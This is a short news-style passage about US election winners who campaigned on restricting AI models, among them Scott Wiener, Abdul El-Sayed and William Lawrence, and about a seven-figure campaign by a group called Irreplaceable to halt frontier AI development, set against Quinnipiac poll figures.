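Several winners campaigned on restricting AI models. Crowell & Moring lists Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat. He wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and make companies report breaches. William Lawrence, also of Michigan, ran mainly against local data centers but also called for a pause in AI development. Their victories show that a candidate can hold such views and win, though a Democrat would have won Wiener's San Francisco district with almost any position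 on AI.

Campaigning has continued since the election. According to AP, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop, so the group will have to persuade many of the 47% who wanted them only to slow down.
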